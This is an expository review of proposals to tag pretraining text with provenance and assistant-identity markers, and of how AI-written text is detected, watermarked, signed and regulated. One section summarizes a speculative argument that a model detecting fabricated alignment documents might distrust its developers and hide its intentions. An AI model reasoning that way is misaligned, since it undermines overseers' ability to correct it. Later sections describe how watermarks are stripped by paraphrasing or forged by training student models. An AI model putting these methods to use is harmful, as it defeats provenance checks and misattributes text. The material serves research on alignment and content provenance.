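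Hubinger and colleagues propose inserting each training document's date and web address at random points in its text, enclosed by special markers. A developer could then specify the source of the text the model should predict, or insert the opening marker and see what source the model fills in. They do not propose a field for the author, but adding one would allow a simple test of self-recognition, in which the model writes a passage and then predicts its author. This test only works if the training loss includes the metadata, so that the model learns to predict it.

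Hubinger and colleagues also want developers to commit to using only genuine metadata in training, and to make that commitment obvious to the model. False metadata in a prompt would be acceptable as long as none appeared in the training data. Under that rule, a developer could put a human tag before an assistant's answers to get a more human style, but the tag would point to the wrong answer when the question was about identity. Hubinger and colleagues mostly want useful research from a predictor, which doesn't need to describe itself.

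A tag with the new model's own name would have another problem. If a model believes it is predicting its own output, any output counts as a correct prediction. "I am Nova" and "I am Aster" would be equally consistent with that belief, because whichever one the model writes is what it predicted. The developer therefore has to supply text that establishes which name is correct.

*A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (Dearnaley, 2024) proposes locking the model into the role of an AI. Its training set would be entirely synthetic and would portray people realistically, including their selfishness and crimes, and AIs as always acting for the well-being of humanity. One pair of tags would surround everything an AI says, thinks or does, and a second pair would surround human words that an AI quotes. When people use the model, the software would start it inside the AI tags and stop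 the output if the model produced the closing AI tag. The model could then quote a murderer, with comments and omissions where necessary, but could not switch to writing as one.

The training loss has to include the closing tag, since the model must learn to produce it when the speaker changes. The plan would fail if the model slipped into selfish human reasoning without first producing that tag. Dearnaley suggests having several models check each other. If three models each behave well 99% of the time and fail independently, a majority of them will behave well 99.97% of the time. Copies of one model could easily share faults, so the real figure might be much lower. He also estimated that the synthetic data for a human-level AI would cost about $40 billion.

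A provenance tag can't also serve as Dearnaley's AI tag. His tag stands for good behavior because every AI in the text it marks behaves well. An accurate provenance tag would also mark text from chatbots that lied to users or gave dangerous advice, so prompting a model with it would not select the well-behaved ones.

### Giving the assistant a new name

Tice and colleagues tried to avoid the existing associations of "AI". They added a new special token to the model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on stories in which the token named a kind and trustworthy being. They then told the model that it was one of these beings. In principle, a model trained this way could learn everything on the web about badly behaved AIs without treating any of it as a description of itself.

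The stories came from a separate project, described in *Special Persona Training*. The project's team generated about forty thousand stories of roughly ten thousand words each, with settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The beings appeared as advisers, village elders or members of a household, and each story illustrated three principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Tice and colleagues used 28,872 of the stories, about 346 million tokens.

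The result was weak. The model chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, but its training data also excluded most discussion of AI. This filtering alone had lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so the comparison can't show how much the stories contributed. Another filtered model, trained on the main set of aligned documents during midtraining, chose the misaligned action only 2.3% of the time.

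Tice and colleagues say the gap arose either because the stories lack direct description or because the main documents match the test questions more closely. If either explanation is right, the effect of the new name remains largely untested. For a better comparison, they suggest taking the main documents and the special-token documents from the same source. If only the name then differed, the comparison would show whether a fresh name helps or whether the model benefits from what it already knows about AI assistants.

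*Special Persona Training* calls the results of its stories "mildly positive" and likewise recommends dense, repetitive statements about good behavior over fiction. The post also warns that a deployed model could become confused if its training misleads it about whether it is an angelic being. A reader replied that the stories could keep the angels as a metaphor while describing the model's situation accurately. A plain new name would avoid the problem more simply, because a developer could truthfully say that Nova is a language model.

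### Marking the assistant throughout pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of tagging the deployed model's own words. They inserted short first-person comments, which judged the preceding text by a written constitution, into about 10% of their pretraining documents. They chose the documents so that harmful and harmless text received equal attention. They put a special token before every comment, with its loss masked, and later put the same token before the assistant's answers in post-training and use. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mix.

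The team compared models that saw the comments throughout pretraining with models that saw the same comments only in midtraining. In moral dilemmas unlike the training documents, the first group chose risky actions less often. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Seeing the comments only in midtraining was enough for models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

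The benefits depended on using a matching format in post-training. In an earlier post, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the team reported that the comments reduced the success of jailbreaks by about 60% when post-training used the same special token. When post-training used a different chat format and token, the benefit vanished and jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often than against the baseline. The absolute changes were small, with the largest reduction from roughly 4.6% to 1.7%. The team also agreed with a reader that the tests were too easy for these models. The later paper still reports that the gains shrink when post-training doesn't match the persona from pretraining.

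Another test showed more directly that information can pass from the tagged comments to the finished assistant. The team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The finished model still cited that article in 4% to 41% of answers to relevant questions, depending on the article, while a model trained without the pretraining comments never did. First-person comments also worked better than third-person ones, which suggests that it helps to present the comments as the assistant's own words rather than as a description of it.

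In the same way, a developer could put accurate statements about the model's name, maker and abilities after the assistant's token during pretraining. Minder and colleagues did not try this. They measured values and safety, not self-reports. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether provenance tags change what a model says about its name, maker or version.

The models from this project could provide a first indication. A different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote all the comments marked with the special token as the assistant's. If style affects a model's stated identity as strongly as it did in the OLMo experiment, the finished assistant might call itself Qwen. The team has released the models, data and code, so anyone could ask the models who made them and compare their answers with the baseline's.

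### Are earlier assistants worth imitating?

One argument against separating a new model from existing AIs is that some of them behaved well. Pretraining text now includes years of conversations with helpful, honest assistants and descriptions of them. Anthropic's persona selection model is the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real and fictional AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them into the assistant. If this is right, earlier assistants are some of the best material for a new one. The main result of Tice and colleagues also relied on the existing category "AI". Their documents described good behavior by AIs in general, and the model behaved that way when a prompt called it an AI. A new special token has none of these associations until the developer creates them.

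Tags that name the source could allow some of this inheritance without leading the model to use the wrong name. A developer could write documents explaining that Nova learned partly from Aster's conversations and shares certain principles with it. Nova could then draw on what it learned about Aster and still identify itself as Nova.

But it is uncertain how much of an assistant's behavior a model adopts along with its name. In the *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* experiments, a large Qwen model identified as Claude in 40.3% of answers after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. On 20 sensitive questions about China, however, the model trained on Claude's answers still asserted the Chinese government's positions far more often than Claude did. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable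 part of China. The model did not adopt Claude's views on this subject along with its name, though Alibaba may have trained Qwen more heavily on this subject than on most others. A developer who wants a model to inherit an earlier assistant's honesty should therefore train for honesty directly rather than rely on a shared identity. The same evidence also makes a wrong name seem less dangerous, at least where post-training has already established firm behavior.

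### Could generalization ignore the tag?

Another objection is that what a model learns about other AIs will affect it whatever tags the developer uses. Models trained on false claims after a masked prefix still believed those claims when the prefix was absent, and explicit warnings did little more to prevent this. A new name might have equally little effect on the belief that AIs deceive their makers, especially once the model recognizes that Nova answers questions and writes code as other assistants do.

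Complete isolation would be undesirable anyway. Nova needs to know that language models invent facts, that their knowledge ends at a certain date and that users try to trick them, and most of the text that explains this is about other AIs. A useful tag would let Nova apply this general knowledge to itself without adopting Aster's name and habits. A tag alone can't specify which facts apply to both, so the training data would need to include many examples of what different assistants have in common and where they differ.

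Minder and colleagues' results suggest the opposite risk, that a model ties what it has learned too closely to one marker. Good behavior learned after one special token helped little when the chat format changed. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The false claims were about the world, and a model can use such information in any role, while the comments taught it how one speaker behaves. An assistant's name and maker seem closer to information about a speaker, so a tag might control them better than it controls beliefs about the world. This inference draws on experiments with different models and training methods, and it needs a direct test.

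### Would a model distrust documents written to shape it?

The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative objection to filling pretraining data with invented accounts of good AIs. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text, and a capable model might recognize these accounts as fabrications because nothing else in the corpus refers to the events they describe. It would then have evidence that its developers had tried to mislead it because they did not trust it. Fiction often portrays a child who discovers that his parents lied about the outside world and rebels against them. A model that adopted this character might hide its intentions from its developers.

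One commenter on the post pointed out that the claim has no empirical support, and thought a model would be more likely to resent later training that changed its values than early training that gave it good ones. Another argued that a model has little awareness of its situation during pretraining, so it would have to remember these documents in detail much later and reason about them. By then it would have trained on synthetic documents made for many other purposes, and would have no obvious reason to single these out. The post's author replied that synthetic exercises for teaching skills are different from documents that make claims about the world, but conceded that the evidence and the conceptual arguments for the worry are weak.

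Both commenters favored telling the model openly that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. A provenance tag would automatically identify them as synthetic. If a developer tagged all synthetic text, the stories about good AIs would also stand out less, because they would carry the same kind of tag as rephrased encyclopedia pages and generated textbooks. If the tags also recorded each document's purpose, neither fact would be hidden from the model.

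Some evidence bears on whether this openness would weaken the intended effect. The first commenter expected no loss, citing the finding that labels and source reliability hardly changed how much a model learned from synthetic documents. The author answered that those experiments used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion, and that larger models with a better understanding of the world might treat labelled documents differently. Two earlier results support some caution. The DOCTAG prefix weakened the habits that synthetic documents were meant to teach, and the tendency to learn less from unreliable sources grew with model size. Open labelling may therefore weaken the effect only slightly now, but more as models grow.

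Labelling removes the concealment, but the developer is still trying to change the model's expectations with accounts of events that never happened. If the labels affect what the model learns, the documents will shape it less. Otherwise, the model will absorb the false accounts despite the disclosure, and it could still object to that if it later reasons about its training.

Developers can avoid much of this dilemma by changing what the documents say. The post recommends Claude's constitution as an example because it sets out principles for Claude and doesn't try to change its beliefs about the world. Similarly, the comments of Minder and colleagues don't need to invent events, because they judge a document the model has just read. However, they attribute Qwen's words to an assistant that didn't yet exist. A tag with separate fields for the model that wrote the text and the character it speaks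 for would make that attribution accurate.

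## Can AI-generated text be identified well enough to tag it?

Minder and colleagues could have filled in both fields of such a tag because they ran the model that wrote the comments. For most web pages, a developer has to infer the author from the wording, a hidden mark or information attached to the page.

### Text from a known source

A developer that generates its own training text can save the model's name and version, the prompt, the date and, for rephrased text, the original page. These records take almost no effort to keep, and they contain facts that nobody could recover from the finished text. If a model turns out to have invented citations, for example, the developer can find every document that model wrote.

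In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) published records of this kind with an open dataset of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. The documentation lists six sources of real images and three synthetic sets, and names the model behind each synthetic set. Z-Image made 5.9 million of the images, FLUX.1-schnell 4.4 million and FLUX.2-klein-4B 3.5 million, together about 13% of the dataset. The documentation also names the four models that wrote new captions. A photograph in the dataset can therefore have a machine-written caption, so a single "real" or "synthetic" label could not describe both. The word "real" also describes only the collection an image came from, and that collection may have drawn on pages where someone had posted generated images.

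A company could also keep the text its chatbot writes for customers and search new web crawls for copies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which explains how companies can comply with the EU's labelling rules, allows such logs only as a supplement to other measures. For privacy reasons, it also requires companies to limit how long they keep them. A log would help a company find text from its own earlier models but not from its competitors' models.

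### How detectors guess the author

Language models tend to write text that other language models can easily predict, and many detectors rely on this. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes several such detectors. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how its probability changes under a language model. Binoculars compares two closely related models, which helps correct for subjects that are predictable whoever writes about them.

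Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Drayson and colleagues used one for resampling that gives each text a raw score z and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). Such classifiers often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so the team divided z by a number T that they fitted to the data. With T = 2, for example, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%. This correction matters if a tag records a probability rather than just a yes or no.

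Accuracy depends on the text as much as on the detector. Open Pangram detected nearly all the texts that people wrote with current models, but only about 72.5% of fully machine-written English texts outside its training data. Its false-positive rate also depends on the cut-off.

Editing affects some detectors far more than others. Binoculars missed most of the jointly written texts, whereas in Armstrong's tests paraphrasing hardly affected detection of machine-written passages. Translation complicates both detection and the definition of AI-written text. If a model translates a German reporter's article into English, the facts and argument are still the reporter's, but all the English wording is the model's. A detector that correctly recognizes that wording as machine-written could lead a developer to tag the reporter's work as AI-written.

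Formulaic human writing can also look machine-made. Contracts, clinical notes and encyclopedia entries repeat standard phrases, which makes them easy to predict. Myakala and colleagues tested this with their own score, aiming for a cut-off that would flag 5% of clean text. A cut-off set from 15 reference documents flagged 21.1% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts, while one set by resampling 100 separate documents of the same type flagged 4.4%. These texts all came from templates, so the test shows how a badly chosen cut-off treats repetitive writing, not how often a detector would flag real contracts. The results still support setting a separate cut-off for each genre.

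### What the errors do to the tags

Suppose a corpus has 3,000 AI-written documents and 7,000 human-written ones, and a detector catches 90% of the AI-written documents and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones. It would tag 2,700 AI-written documents and 140 human-written ones as AI, so about 95% of its tags would be correct (2,700/2,840). The 300 AI-written documents it missed would make up about 4% of the untagged documents (300/7,160).

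In general, if π is the AI-written share, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct tags is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table shows how the result changes with each quantity.

| AI-written share | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AI tags that are correct | AI-written share of untagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 95% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% | 4.3% |
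| 30% | 72.5% | 2% | 94% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 90% | 2% | 74% | 0.6% |
| 6% | 90% | 5% | 53% | 0.7% |

Raising the false positive rate from 2% to 5% more than doubles the share of tags that are wrong, from 5% to 11%, but hardly changes the untagged text. Lowering the detection rate leaves more AI-generated text untagged but has little effect on the share of tags that are wrong. A developer who wants the untagged text to be almost purely human should accept more false positives to get a higher detection rate, while one who wants reliable tags should accept a lower detection rate to get fewer false positives.

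The 6% rows are close to the share measured on .edu and .gov addresses. There, nearly half the AI tags assigned by a detector with 5% false positives would be wrong. These sites also publish many regulations, forms and abstracts, so their false-positive rate may be higher than average. If so, the errors would be systematic. The model would learn that the AI tag often precedes official prose, and a prompt with a human tag would steer it slightly away from that style.

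### Screening a whole corpus

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which collections contain a lot of synthetic text. The score that Myakala and colleagues designed is for this purpose. It measures three properties of each document, namely the variety of its vocabulary, how sharply the frequency of its rarer phrases falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. After averaging each property over the corpus, it compares the resulting set of numbers f with human text from before chatbots:

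s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here μ is the average of the three properties in the human text, and Σ measures how much they normally vary, separately and together. A high score means that the corpus differs from the human text by more than ordinary variation would explain. Random errors on single documents partly cancel out in the average, but errors caused by genre do not, so the human text has to be of the same genre as the corpus.

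The evidence for the score is slight. In corpora of 20 short documents, its rank correlation with the true synthetic share was 0.93, but vocabulary alone reached 0.97 because the synthetic documents were repetitive templates, which a vocabulary count detects easily. Myakala and colleagues also tried text from four small language models, but each comparison had only 12 generated and 12 clean documents, and none used text from a leading model. The three-model comparison took at least 3,674 processor-hours per billion tokens on a single core, without the usual optimizations. At that rate, a trillion-token corpus would take millions of processor-hours.

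One of their experiments shows a danger of deleting text based on such a score. They mixed documents stating eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70% synthetic, then removed the highest-scoring parts. A model trained on the remaining text could recall all eight facts until they had removed 75% of the corpus, when recall fell to six. By then all the synthetic text was gone, and the last cuts had deleted documents containing the facts, which would have stayed in the corpus if they had been wrongly tagged instead.

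### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generating software adds as it chooses words. Google's SynthID-Text was the first such system in public use for a language model. According to *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026), SynthID-Text combines the preceding text with a secret key to produce a seed for each new token. The seed determines a set of scores for all possible next tokens. Anyone with the key can recompute these scores, which look random to everyone else.

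The software then holds a tournament, which *MirrorMark* (2026) describes. For L rounds, it draws 2^L candidate tokens according to the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them at random. The token with the higher score in each pair advances, each round uses a new set of scores, and the last remaining token goes into the text. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) gives the effect of one round on a token w with probability p(w):

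new p(w) = p(w) × [p(w) + 2 × (total probability of tokens with lower scores)].

The first term in the brackets covers pairs in which both candidates are w, and the second covers pairs in which w beats a different token. Suppose that "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50% and that "large" has the higher score. Its probability rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 75%. Across all keys, "big" has the higher score just as often, so each word's average probability is still 50%.

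If a token already has a 99% probability, a round can only move it to about 98% or 99.99%. Predictable text, such as a standard formula or a famous quotation, therefore carries little of the watermark.

To test a passage, the detector recomputes its tokens' scores and averages them. In unmarked text, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5, with a standard error of 1/√(12n) for n tokens and one round. A marked passage might average 0.55. By chance, about 11% of unmarked passages with 50 tokens would average at least that high, as would 0.7% of those with 200 tokens and one in two million of those with 800. More rounds provide more evidence per token, but short text is still the hardest to test.

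### How often watermark detectors succeed

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured error rates for a newer watermark from Meta. They watermarked a model's answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, with an average answer length of 150 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector recognized 63.3% of these answers. On a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, false positives never exceeded the rate the team had chosen. Human judges found no significant difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers, and 79% of their comparisons were ties.

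Meta's team, which developed TextSeal, says it is easier to detect than SynthID-Text at the same diversity of output. The comparison used the simple average test for SynthID-Text instead of Google's trained detector. The team left out the trained detector because its false-positive rate can't be fixed in advance and it doesn't transfer well between subjects. Both problems would also affect anyone tagging a web crawl.

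Machine writing is harder to detect in documents that also contain human writing, because the unmarked words dilute the pattern. In one experiment, a test of the whole document failed to detect a 400-token marked passage inserted into Wikipedia text once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. A search through smaller sections, with a correction for the number of sections tried, still found the passage in a 12,000-token document. The search also worked in an 8,000-token document when the passage was split into three pieces, but did worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. A successful search shows roughly which part of the document a model wrote, so a developer could tag that part alone.

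Editing a passage weakens its watermark. Both watermarks in Meta's tests computed each token's score from that token and the three before it, so changing one token invalidates its own score and the next three. If an editor changes a random 10% of tokens, about 66% of the scores remain valid (0.9⁴), and the passage would have to be about 2.3 times as long to provide equally strong evidence. If the editor changes 30%, only about 24% remain valid, and the passage would have to be about 17 times as long. Translation replaces every token, so it should remove the watermark entirely.

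*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reported detection from as few as 25 tokens, but its method raises the probability of a chosen set of words and so changes what the model tends to write. SynthID-Text and TextSeal avoid that change, which is one reason to accept their weaker detection in short passages.

A watermark also covers only the text that its provider chooses to mark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of SynthID-Text in Google's programming interface for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which matched Google's own description, although Google had added it to Gemini's website and app. Companies that generate web pages in bulk are more likely to use a programming interface than a chat window, so much of the synthetic text a crawler finds could be unmarked even if the same model's chat answers are watermarked. Anyone who runs an open model on their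 own computer can also leave the watermark out.

Checking a page against many companies' watermarks raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written pages, and their errors are independent, at least one detector will flag about 18% of those pages (1 − 0.99²⁰). Lowering each detector's rate to 0.1% reduces the total to about 2%, but each detector then misses more watermarked text.

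A company looking for text its own models generated avoids this problem because it already has the key. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) cites a 2011 method that Google presumably used to keep Google Translate's output out of later training data. A chatbot developer could tag text from its earlier models the same way, which would be especially useful for teaching a new model which text its predecessors wrote.

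### Watermark traces in trained models

A watermark can also reveal that a model was trained on marked text, even without access to the training data. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) generated instructions and answers with one Llama model and fine-tuned another on them, varying the share that was watermarked. The ordinary detector did not work well on the second model's output because the remaining pattern was too weak. So they fed the second model watermarked text and checked whether its next-token predictions favored tokens that the watermark detector scores highly.

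When 5% of the fine-tuning text carried the watermark, a test for its traces in the model gave a result that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. The test did not require the exact training documents, but it did require access to the model's predicted probabilities. When only the model's written answers were available, about 10% of the fine-tuning text had to be watermarked to reach the same confidence. The test also had to count each combination of tokens only once and ignore those the model could copy from its input. Without these precautions, it gave strong positive results for models that had never been trained on watermarked text.

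Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace without removing it. The probability of seeing such a result by chance rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the evidence was still very strong. The trace was much weaker when the watermark computed each score from more of the preceding tokens, because longer sequences rarely recur in training.

In the TextSeal study, traces of all three tested watermarks also passed from a 14-billion-parameter teacher to a 3-billion-parameter student through reasoning examples. If a company had watermarked its chatbot's answers, testing another model for traces of the watermark could give outsiders better evidence of distillation than the model calling itself Claude. But a developer couldn't use this test to decide which documents to tag. Both studies used fine-tuning on small datasets, so they don't show how well a trace would survive among trillions of tokens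 in pretraining.

### Signed metadata

Publishers can also state a file's origin in metadata and sign the statement cryptographically. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The publisher's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the content, then signs the hash and the statement with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the content, its hash no longer matches the signed one and the check fails.

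Metadata with a valid signature is much stronger evidence of a text's origin than a detector's guess, and it can be detailed. The European Commission's code encourages companies to include their name, the AI system's name and the time of generation, and lets them add the model's version. These details would fill in most of a detailed provenance tag. The usual problem is that the metadata is missing, and its absence doesn't show who wrote the text.

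Metadata can accompany a PDF or a word-processor file, but according to the code, "free-form text cannot transport metadata", so a paragraph copied into a web form loses it. A signature also can't show that the signer told the truth about how the text was produced.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that software can detect. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Organizations that use AI to write about matters of public interest must also label the published text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

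The code of practice sets out technical steps for meeting the marking duty. Files that can hold metadata need both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text of more than 200 tokens needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. The European Commission accepts compliance with the code as an adequate way to meet the duty, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are adequate. Detectors of unmarked text don't count as a substitute for marking, because the code's drafters judged them not yet mature enough.

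Several exceptions matter for training data. Reed Smith lists AI translations, source code and short outputs among the material that companies do not have to mark. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, adds standard editing that leaves the substance and meaning unchanged. A model could therefore reword much of an article without the company having to mark the result. The law also does not add watermarks to synthetic pages that were already online.

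China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, also cover text. Providers must show a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in between, and put their name or code and a content number in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must check the metadata. If it is missing and they find other signs of AI generation, they must label the content as suspected AI output. A provider may omit the visible notice at a user's request if it explains the user's responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months.

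California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text, so it has almost no direct effect on a text corpus. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's starting date to August 2, 2026, and, starting in 2027, bars large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data.

### Do the marks reach the training corpus?

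Extraction software turns a web page into training text by keeping the main passage and dropping menus, styling and most of the underlying code. A watermark is part of the wording, so it survives if the passage stays intact and long enough. Metadata is lost unless the developer reads it before extraction. A visible notice usually survives in an opening paragraph but not in a footer. A notice that survives becomes ordinary document text, and the model trains on it as an unmasked tag.

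Developers can prevent some of these losses by looking for labels in the original page code, which Common Crawl stores, and copying them into the dataset's records before extracting the text. The European code's instruction to preserve metadata applies when a provider's AI system transforms a file into a new output, but as worded it does not cover building a training corpus.

Filters can remove marks as well. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) study marks that copyright owners add to their text to find out who trained on it. They warn that developers may filter out unusual token sequences, and propose using plausible passages about invented things instead. These are harder to filter but put false statements into the corpus, which would not be worthwhile for a developer who only wants to know where text came from.

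Access to watermark detectors may be an even greater obstacle. Companies that sign the code must offer free detection, but for plain text they may limit it to verified experts with a legitimate need. The code's examples of such experts include regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups, but not rival AI companies that want to tag billions of pages. Reed Smith reports that providers have until February 2, 2027 to make watermark detection interoperable. That could reduce the number of separate tools but would not by itself open them to everyone.

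### Removing and forging marks

Many people have reasons to remove a mark. A student may want to hide a chatbot's help, a marketing firm may fear that search engines will rank labelled pages lower, and a company that distills a competitor's model may want to avoid detection. Paraphrasing a text with another model often defeats a watermark, and copying the text into a new file leaves the metadata behind. Companies that follow the European code must use their terms of use to prohibit tampering with metadata, and may not sell tools for removing marks. The Chinese measures ban malicious removal, alteration and forgery outright. Neither set of rules can do much about someone who rewrites a text privately with an open model.

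Forging a watermark is harder than removing one, but possible. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained student models on watermarked text until they produced the watermark themselves, without the watermarking software. Someone could use this method to publish offensive text that appears to come from another company's model. In a training corpus, this text would be tagged with the wrong author, and it is the kind of text a developer would least want its model to associate with itself. The student models lost much of their ability to produce the watermark after more training on ordinary text, and they needed many examples to learn watermarks that barely change a model's probabilities.

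Tagging could also give people new reasons to mislabel text. A writer who doesn't want AI companies to use an essay might mark it as AI-generated, hoping they will discard it. If developers gave more weight to human writing, publishers would have a reason to present AI text as human. A signature could prove which publisher made that claim, but not that a person wrote the text.
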